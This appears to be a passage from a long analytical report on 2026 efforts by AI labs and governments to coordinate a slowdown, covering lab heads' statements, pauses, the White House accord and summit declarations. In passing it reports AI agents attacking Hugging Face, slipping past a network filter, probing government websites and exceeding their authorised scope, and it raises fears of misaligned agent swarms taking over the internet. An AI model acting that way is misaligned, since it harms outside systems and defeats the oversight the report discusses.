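Many safety researchers at the labs hold views that go well beyond anything in Pacing the Frontier. In 2025, critics of the labs argued that any researcher who would prefer an international ban on superhuman AI to the current race should say so publicly. Several then did, but others refused, and the argument that followed was mainly about whether a lack of common knowledge keeps the race going.

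People who want researchers to speak out think politicians are largely unaware that some researchers would prefer a halt. In their experience, politicians are unsure whether the danger is real and look to the people closest to the technology. Politicians hear from them that there are risks, but a researcher could say that to argue for funding her lab, or for letting it win before someone careless does. They seldom hear a lab employee say that she would rather everyone stopped, her own company included, and works there only because the others won't stop. Some elected officials have noticed that they don't hear this. On this view, the silence helps prevent a halt, because researchers don't ask for one they think is impossible, and officials don't consider one the experts aren't asking for.

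Fear also plays a part. One former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind recalled being afraid to talk publicly even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving, though he could later find few concrete things worth fearing. He concluded that people in such companies mostly keep track of what everyone else is keeping track of, so a few who speak plainly can shift what the rest consider safe to say. A researcher at Anthropic said they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of people at other labs felt the same way, but they saw no sign of such a group.

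The other side thinks policy is the real obstacle. A ban may be desirable in theory, they say, but no government is close to adopting one, and a badly designed one could do harm. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton already say the situation is dangerous, so statements from a few dozen lesser-known employees would add little. Many lab researchers keep quiet about a ban because they don't want one. Some expect a pause to do more good later, when there is better evidence of misbehaving models and AI can do part of the safety work. If half of a lab's safety staff called for a halt and the other half disagreed, politicians would learn only that the experts are divided.

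Speaking out may also reduce safety staff's influence. If a researcher embarrasses the company, senior managers may start to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them when making decisions about a real model. Memos and internal discussion channels carry less risk. One opponent added that if safety researchers were expected to declare support for a ban, peer pressure would soon produce declarations that nobody could trust.

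The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. The doubts already seem to be well known inside the labs, judging by how Coxon's colleagues reacted to his resignation. A memo can correct any remaining misunderstanding there, but it can't reach officials or a rival's staff, who may still be guessing wrong.

The July statement, Pacing the Frontier, is weaker evidence than it looks on whether silence hides agreement. One sceptic had predicted that fewer than 50 lab employees would sign a plea to shut down every lab, including their own. More than 1,100 signed the statement, but it contained no such plea, so the prediction remains untested. Coxon's case shows that some signatories held much stronger views than the statement expressed. Both sides need to know how many did, and the staff survey suggested earlier could measure this.

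The evidence so far slightly favours the sceptics about whether policy would follow. American officials have had the lab heads' extinction warning since 2023 and the employees' request since July 2026, and the federal government has not turned either into a limit on development. But we can't infer from the response to a mild request how officials would respond to a blunt one. Washington's attitude to AI did shift sharply in 2023. One side of the 2025 argument credits people who spoke openly, while the other credits ChatGPT, which let every official see for himself what the technology could do. The two 2023 letters came out only months after ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate from its effects.

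### The letter that got results

Some critics think letters like these achieve nothing. Axios argued in 2024 that with tens of billions of dollars already committed, "it will take more than a list of signatures" to change the companies' course. Once companies are in a race, it added, they always seem to move faster than the people asking them to consider the consequences. Google, for instance, was more cautious until ChatGPT's success convinced its leaders and investors that they had no choice.

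Pacing the Frontier drew similar responses. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the labs' leaders that "it is their company. They could just stop." Others saw an attempt by established companies to keep new competitors out. Sinofsky is right in one sense, since Amodei could slow Anthropic tomorrow. But in the two-lab table, slowing down gets Anthropic 0 if the others race on, so both a hypocrite and someone who sincerely prefers a joint slowdown would be expected to keep going. Refusing to slow down after the others had agreed to would be stronger evidence of hypocrisy.

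Axios named one open letter that worked. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly every employee signed a letter demanding his return. He was back within days. The employees had several advantages over the people who sign letters about AI risk. They asked a few identifiable people for one specific act, and said they might leave for Microsoft if it didn't happen. Each could see that nearly all the others had signed, which made leaving look much less risky than it would have alone, and the board could see that it might soon be in charge of a company with no employees. They also had a financial interest in Altman's return, since his removal threatened the value of their shares.

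Neither the 560 people who wrote to Pichai nor the signatories of Pacing the Frontier threatened to leave. The second group included several labs' most important scientists, so a threat from them would have carried weight. But an Anthropic researcher who would quit if enough people at other labs felt the same could learn from the list only that many of them wanted tools. That researcher would have learned much more from a letter that asked each signatory to stop work once a stated number at every lab had promised the same, though such a letter would presumably have attracted far fewer names.

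## What followed when the heads of rival labs called for a slowdown together?

Most lab employees who sign open letters can't stop a training run, but the head of a lab can. In April 2026 Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why a few such leaders found it so hard to agree (Grace, 2026). She named four who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while leading companies that build it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asked whether a pause would really not happen if the four talked and decided that they wanted to pause together. She granted that China's leader would have to agree as well, but suspected that the four weren't trying as hard as they could.

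Her question assumes that all four would rather restrain together than race alone. If so, they are in an assurance game and lack only confidence in one another, which they could gain by talking. If one of them would race whatever the others did, or if his investors would make him, talking would not be enough. The following autumn, all four publicly endorsed a slower pace on the same day, which partly answered the question.

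### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei (2026) was the first to call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he saw the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning to every lab. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

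He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
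3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it, rather than that development halts. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time, so nobody could have used the extra time well. The fact that he did not sign that year's pause letter was therefore weak evidence of what he would do once the models were stronger.

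Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports the times of the replies. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who by then chaired Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

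One lab made a written proposal and the others answered it, which Charness's experiments suggest is a good way to coordinate. But the others committed to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman made the only promise that matched one of Amodei's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. He added that his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. His statement covers what OpenAI can do by itself, but not whether two labs may agree on how fast to develop AI.

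Musk soon qualified his three words. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed. In the four-lab game, a lab should hold back only if the chance that all three rivals will do so is above 2/3. Suppose Amodei was 95 percent sure that Altman would hold back and equally sure about Hassabis. He would still need to put Musk's chance at about 74 percent or more, despite Musk's remark about research.

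Musk's version could even make restraint harder to sustain. A lab that continues its research but keeps its best models to itself shows its rivals less of what it can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay before progress becomes visible turns the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

By that evening, each of the four knew that the others had endorsed a slower pace and that all of them had seen the endorsements. The wish to slow down was therefore close to common knowledge among them. But none of them had named a speed, a date or a model size. Berkowitz, writing the next morning, doubted that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

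### Answers from Meta, Washington and Beijing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join them. On 15 September he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position is coherent, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that sees a high enough hazard gains by slowing down even if its rival races on, so it needs no agreement. The position fails if the danger falls mostly on outsiders, or if a lab notices it too late.

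President Trump refused more bluntly. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", to which Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Beijing was also unreceptive, and the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. The refusals most damaged Amodei's second and third steps, which depend on governments.

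On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a White House accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

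Zuckerberg's company and a president hostile to a slowdown could both sign because these measures don't require anyone to go slower. Rivals therefore learn little from the accord about one another's willingness to restrain themselves. It does give the same six companies an occasion to report to the same government, which none of the 12 September statements did.

### Who paused, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work between August and November. OpenAI explained its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's next pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in the first two rows, is training by trial and reward.

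| When | Company | What it stopped | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its models had caused less severe incidents during cyber evaluations |
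| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

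In every row but the last, the company had just had trouble with its own models. The August pauses began before the heads of the labs had endorsed one another, so those endorsements can't explain them. OpenAI's late September pause came within two weeks of Altman's reply to Amodei, and agreeing publicly may have made it easier for him to stop. But press explanations all concern OpenAI's own agents. The Associated Press tied the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India pointed to the 20 September incident.

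OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence that its September pause had little to do with confidence in its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company said it had paused at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI, one of the two leading labs, was still saying this nearly three months after the heads of the labs had agreed in public. The pause resembles Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in that each side gave up something that had become a liability to itself.

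Anthropic and Google kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a programmer hostile to Anthropic's claims, notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), also a hostile account, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's plan correct two months earlier.

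These launches are poor evidence of bad faith, because a model released in October may have finished most of its training in the summer, and Amodei had said that pacing would not stop technical progress. The launches do show that the lab heads' agreement did not visibly interrupt the product race. A rival trying to decide whether Google had slowed down would have seen only the launches, which would look the same either way.

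### Two statements on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of text. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy. If the work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

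Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

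Amodei had meanwhile become convinced that voluntary steps were not enough, because only a law could make every lab comply. He proposed five principles for one:

- Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit frontier models.
- Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators.
- A new model with much greater abilities waits 60 to 90 days at first before it helps to build the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
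- The government can block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability if their developers lack matching safeguards.

He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it could speed up work on its successor. Amodei wrote that no AI could yet build its successor without human involvement, but that one might soon.

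A binding rule of this sort changes the payoffs. If every lab faced a court order for skipping the waiting period, each could hold back without guessing at the others' intentions. Amodei's 14 days would be useful practice for such a rule, but rivals have no comparable assurance that he will keep to them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They reasoned that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor what the model does. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's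 control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

To measure progress, OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, and decided to publish its own figures over time although they are commercially sensitive. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives a passage the overall probability P and the passage consists of N pieces, the perplexity is

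P^(−1/N).

Published perplexity figures could help rivals, since a lab that sees another's progress level off has some reason to believe the other has slowed down. But according to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2^−300, but one lab cuts the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 125. The first lab reports a perplexity of 8 and the second about 5.3, although the models predict the passage equally well. Labs would need to agree on the text and the method before they could use perplexity to set a common limit.

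Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI named no threshold, timetable or enforcer. OpenAI's statement is still closer to a promise about outcomes than anything from 12 September, because OpenAI said what it would give up. It also asked other labs to make a matching commitment, but a lab could not show that it was keeping such a commitment until superintelligence was near.

### What the delay tells rivals

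The delay is a costly signal only if Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China.

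Tech Trenches replies that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new start, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay on 26 October, when the prospectus for its listing said it had put off training a new base model for more than a month. The shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

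The prospectus makes it very probable that the delay is real, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a company that lies to investors in such a document risks legal trouble. Anthropic also listed the delay there as a risk to its business before Amodei presented it as leadership.

How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is harder to settle. It kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, in which a six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

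Amodei and Lifland are measuring different losses. If Anthropic releases a model six weeks late, it may lose sales for six weeks, but its research toward more powerful AI continues with the models and computers it already has. The estimate also depends on how quickly AI can take over AI research, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Still, two to three days is a small loss for a lab that cares mainly about winning the race to self-improving AI.

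In the two-lab game, a signal deters a lab that means to race from pretending only if the lab loses more than 1 point by sending it, the same threshold as for the penalty for a broken promise. A sincere lab would give up as many as 2 points to move from joint racing to joint restraint. If Lifland is right, a pretender would gain overall whenever its delay persuaded a rival to lose more than two or three days.

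That is a reason for rivals to answer one small step with another. If OpenAI delayed one training run by six weeks in return, and both labs kept researching, any deception by either lab would have been small, and they could go on to larger steps. In its statement that day, OpenAI instead offered published perplexity figures and pointed to a pause that was already two months old.

Rivals may learn more from some of Anthropic's other measures. RogerDearnaley, commenting below StanislavKrym's post, argues that readers should count all the measures together, including the staff that Anthropic moved. Researchers at rival labs have friends at Anthropic and could probably find out whether those moves happened. The 14-day rule would also matter more than the training delay if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimates that following it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation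 of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. But outsiders are less able to check this measure than any of the others. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the new model.

Amodei had earlier made what looks like a larger sacrifice. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. But this was a delay in release, and a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

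Anthropic's old pledge to pause, and the version that depended on its lead, were promises about the future. A delay that has already begun is better evidence than either, because Anthropic has lost something whether or not its rivals follow. Rivals can reasonably conclude that it will give up some weeks of sales for safety, but not that it would accept falling behind, which is the outcome scored 0 in the two-lab table.

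Lifland wants a signal that requires a much greater sacrifice. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely.

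The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, longer than any American lead could cover, so China would have to take part. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he says American companies lead by at most 6 to 12 months, and he had written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. By his own figures, American labs couldn't get the time he wants unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. He hopes to lengthen the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protecting models better against theft.

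Anthropic's strategy of setting an example also has a drawback. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Altman's quick promise of evaluators fits this account. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and so encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He also considers those practices badly inadequate, even where rivals do copy them.

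### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend their industry's rules to suit themselves, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of this in 2025, saying it was using fear to get the rules it wanted. Late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their talk of pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a fair test, which required action instead of more words, and Anthropic's delay met it at least in part.

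His charge gained support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only if the model threatened imminent, large-scale harm, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic then promised to revise the part about state law. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that federal law should be a floor that states could go beyond, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislators' staff, not the public.

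The rules Amodei proposes would apply only to labs at or near the frontier. That spares small companies, but a company trying to catch up would face the same tests and waiting periods as Anthropic with much less money to pay for them. Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI video tools. He argued that Amodei gives a regulator the power to stop a model but doesn't explain how to keep the regulator honest.

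On the other side, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open and are mostly wary of the industry. The leaked bill is a partial counterexample because its text became public by accident, though the criticism that followed led Anthropic to promise changes.

The suspicion makes Amodei's call for a law less informative to rivals. A lab would ask for such a law whether it wanted to burden its competitors or to slow everyone down, so the call fails Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test. The motive matters much less once a law exists. If every frontier lab must wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, OpenAI can count on Anthropic's restraint even if Anthropic supported the rule for selfish reasons. OpenAI would instead need to know whether the rule is enforceable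 and treats the two companies alike.

### Dates for the auditors

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss how to carry out the September accord. They set two deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

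These were the first common deadlines to come out of the autumn's declarations, and they make a failure easier to identify than a vague promise to "pace" does. If one company has no auditor in January, the other five can point to a clear failure, provided that the companies or the White House make it known. A company that hired an auditor because it expected the others to do so will also learn within a few weeks whether they did.

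The deadlines concern control of the models, which the Hugging Face attack had shown to be poor, and none of them limits how fast a company may train. Meta could meet them all without accepting a general slowdown, which Zuckerberg considers unnecessary. A lab could pass an audit of how well it monitors its agents and keeps them out of other people's systems while still training its next model as fast as its computers allowed.

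## What do summit declarations tell each government about the others?

The six companies that agreed to appoint auditors under the White House accord are all American, but Washington's main argument against a pause concerns China. The steps American labs can take together therefore depend partly on what the two governments expect of each other. Since 2023, governments have agreed on a joint text about AI at each of four summits, and the American and Chinese presidents have reached understandings of their own, but no court or inspector enforces any of these agreements.

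### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed to identify the risks together, to build suitable policies at home and to keep meeting. The declaration leaves every country free to choose its own rules and to develop AI as fast as it likes.

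A government that meant to race would have signed this declaration as readily as one that wanted limits, so neither signature revealed much about intentions. But each government learned that the other would publicly acknowledge the danger, which helps against the misunderstanding that Askell and colleagues feared between such countries.

The Bletchley governments also backed a scientific report on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, nearly 100 experts contributed, and some 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. In February 2025, Anthropic cited its finding that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The report may have been worth more than the signatures, because a report that both governments can read might settle the kind of doubt about a shared fact that Acharya and Ramsay modelled, which assurances can't do. However,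 it can't establish how decisive a lead in AI would be.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministers' statement on AI safety, but China did not. Sixteen companies signed a more demanding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

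In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and France's Mistral had not. These companies may still test their models for safety, but American labs had no published frameworks from the three Chinese companies to read.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. The evaluators work for or with SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and their demanding criteria explain some of the low scores. But the companies generally did not specify the capabilities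 at which they would pause, which matters however strict the criteria are. Without that information, a rival can't tell whether a company is keeping its promise to stop.

### What a refusal reveals

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved the emphasis from danger to opportunity. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy, with attention to access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" for similar reasons.

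A refusal is a public signal too, and it can be more informative than a signature when most governments would sign whatever their views. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Beijing thought there was an even chance that Washington would accept limits on AI. If 95 percent of governments open to limits would sign a mild text, and so would 70 percent of those opposed, a signature would raise Beijing's estimate only from 50 to 58 percent, while a refusal would lower it to 14 percent.

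This calculation assumes that governments refuse to sign because they dislike limits. Washington's reasons fitted that assumption, but Britain's stated reasons suggested the opposite. A rival who looked only at the list of signatories would have grouped the two governments together.

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States, China and Britain all signed. A rival can learn little from Washington's return as a signatory, because the declaration contained no limits that Washington might have objected to.

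Seven months later, Finland and Norway led a declaration that asked for more. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reports that it called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory safety steps before companies release models. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but the three governments that matter most to frontier labs did not.

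| Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

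Joe Biden's administration signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but Donald Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris. A government that relied on the Bletchley signature to predict American policy would have been wrong within fifteen months.

Britain's refusal to back the last text was a misleading sign of its views. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the backers Britain's "natural allies". According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he thought the government wanted to stay in step with the United States partly because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. On this account, Britain refused because the United States was refusing, and its own view of human control had little to do with it. Ten weeks later, its prime minister was calling for a worldwide agreement on human control.

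### From nuclear weapons to all major operations

Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in Peru in November 2024 to a narrower form of human control, under which people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so each could see that the other had stated it publicly.

The understanding probably required little of either side, since no leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It resembles the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in that respect. It could still be useful, because a general who suspects that the other side has automated its launch decisions has a reason to automate his own to avoid being slower, and a clear public denial weakens that reason. But neither government offered a way to check, and the relevant software is among the most secret either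 of them has.

Trump and Xi appeared to extend the principle when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

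The evidence for an agreement is weaker than it was in 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, but vaguer because it mentions no military limit.

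Even Bessent's version leaves the main term undefined. The Czech news site Centrum.cz asks, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough or someone would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The machine could then in effect be making the decisions even if a human approved each one.

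That same day, the leaders joined Russia in a written declaration that repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence about nuclear war, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Comparing this with the AI understanding is a little unfair, because the nuclear sentence was 41 years old and needed no drafting. Still, a Chinese official judging how firmly Washington held to the AI understanding would notice that only the nuclear principle was in writing. An American official would notice that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's wording.

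### One dialogue with two names

The presidents had been talking about AI since their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of that summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented the outcome as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

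China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, but that effort stalled. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the presidents confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for reporting serious incidents.

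Each government then described the outcome. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet and a comment by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes China's foreign ministry, and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports what the ministry's spokesman said two days later.

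| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| The talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next due by November | A dialogue on AI, next due in November |
| Serious incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Worldwide rules | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

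The two accounts agree on the dialogue, its timing, its general subject and the channel. Those points are close to common knowledge between the governments, because each has stated them publicly and can see that the other has. The name is not, because Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term but Beijing declined to confirm it.

Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including what companies sell today, while the people who signed the Superintelligence Statement in 2025 meant systems far beyond human ability that don't yet exist. An agreement about the risks of "super intelligence" could therefore be about this year's hacking incidents or about a future loss of control. The two governments lack the shared standards of interpretation that Lewis required, including a shared meaning for this term.

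The last row matters more for expectations. A state that thinks the United Nations should lead on AI might regard talks with Washington as a first step towards rules for everyone. Kratsios announced in advance that the United States would not take the next step. At the UN a few days earlier, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. China loses nothing by supporting a UN process that it expects the United States to block, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept limits itself.

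### The round planned for November

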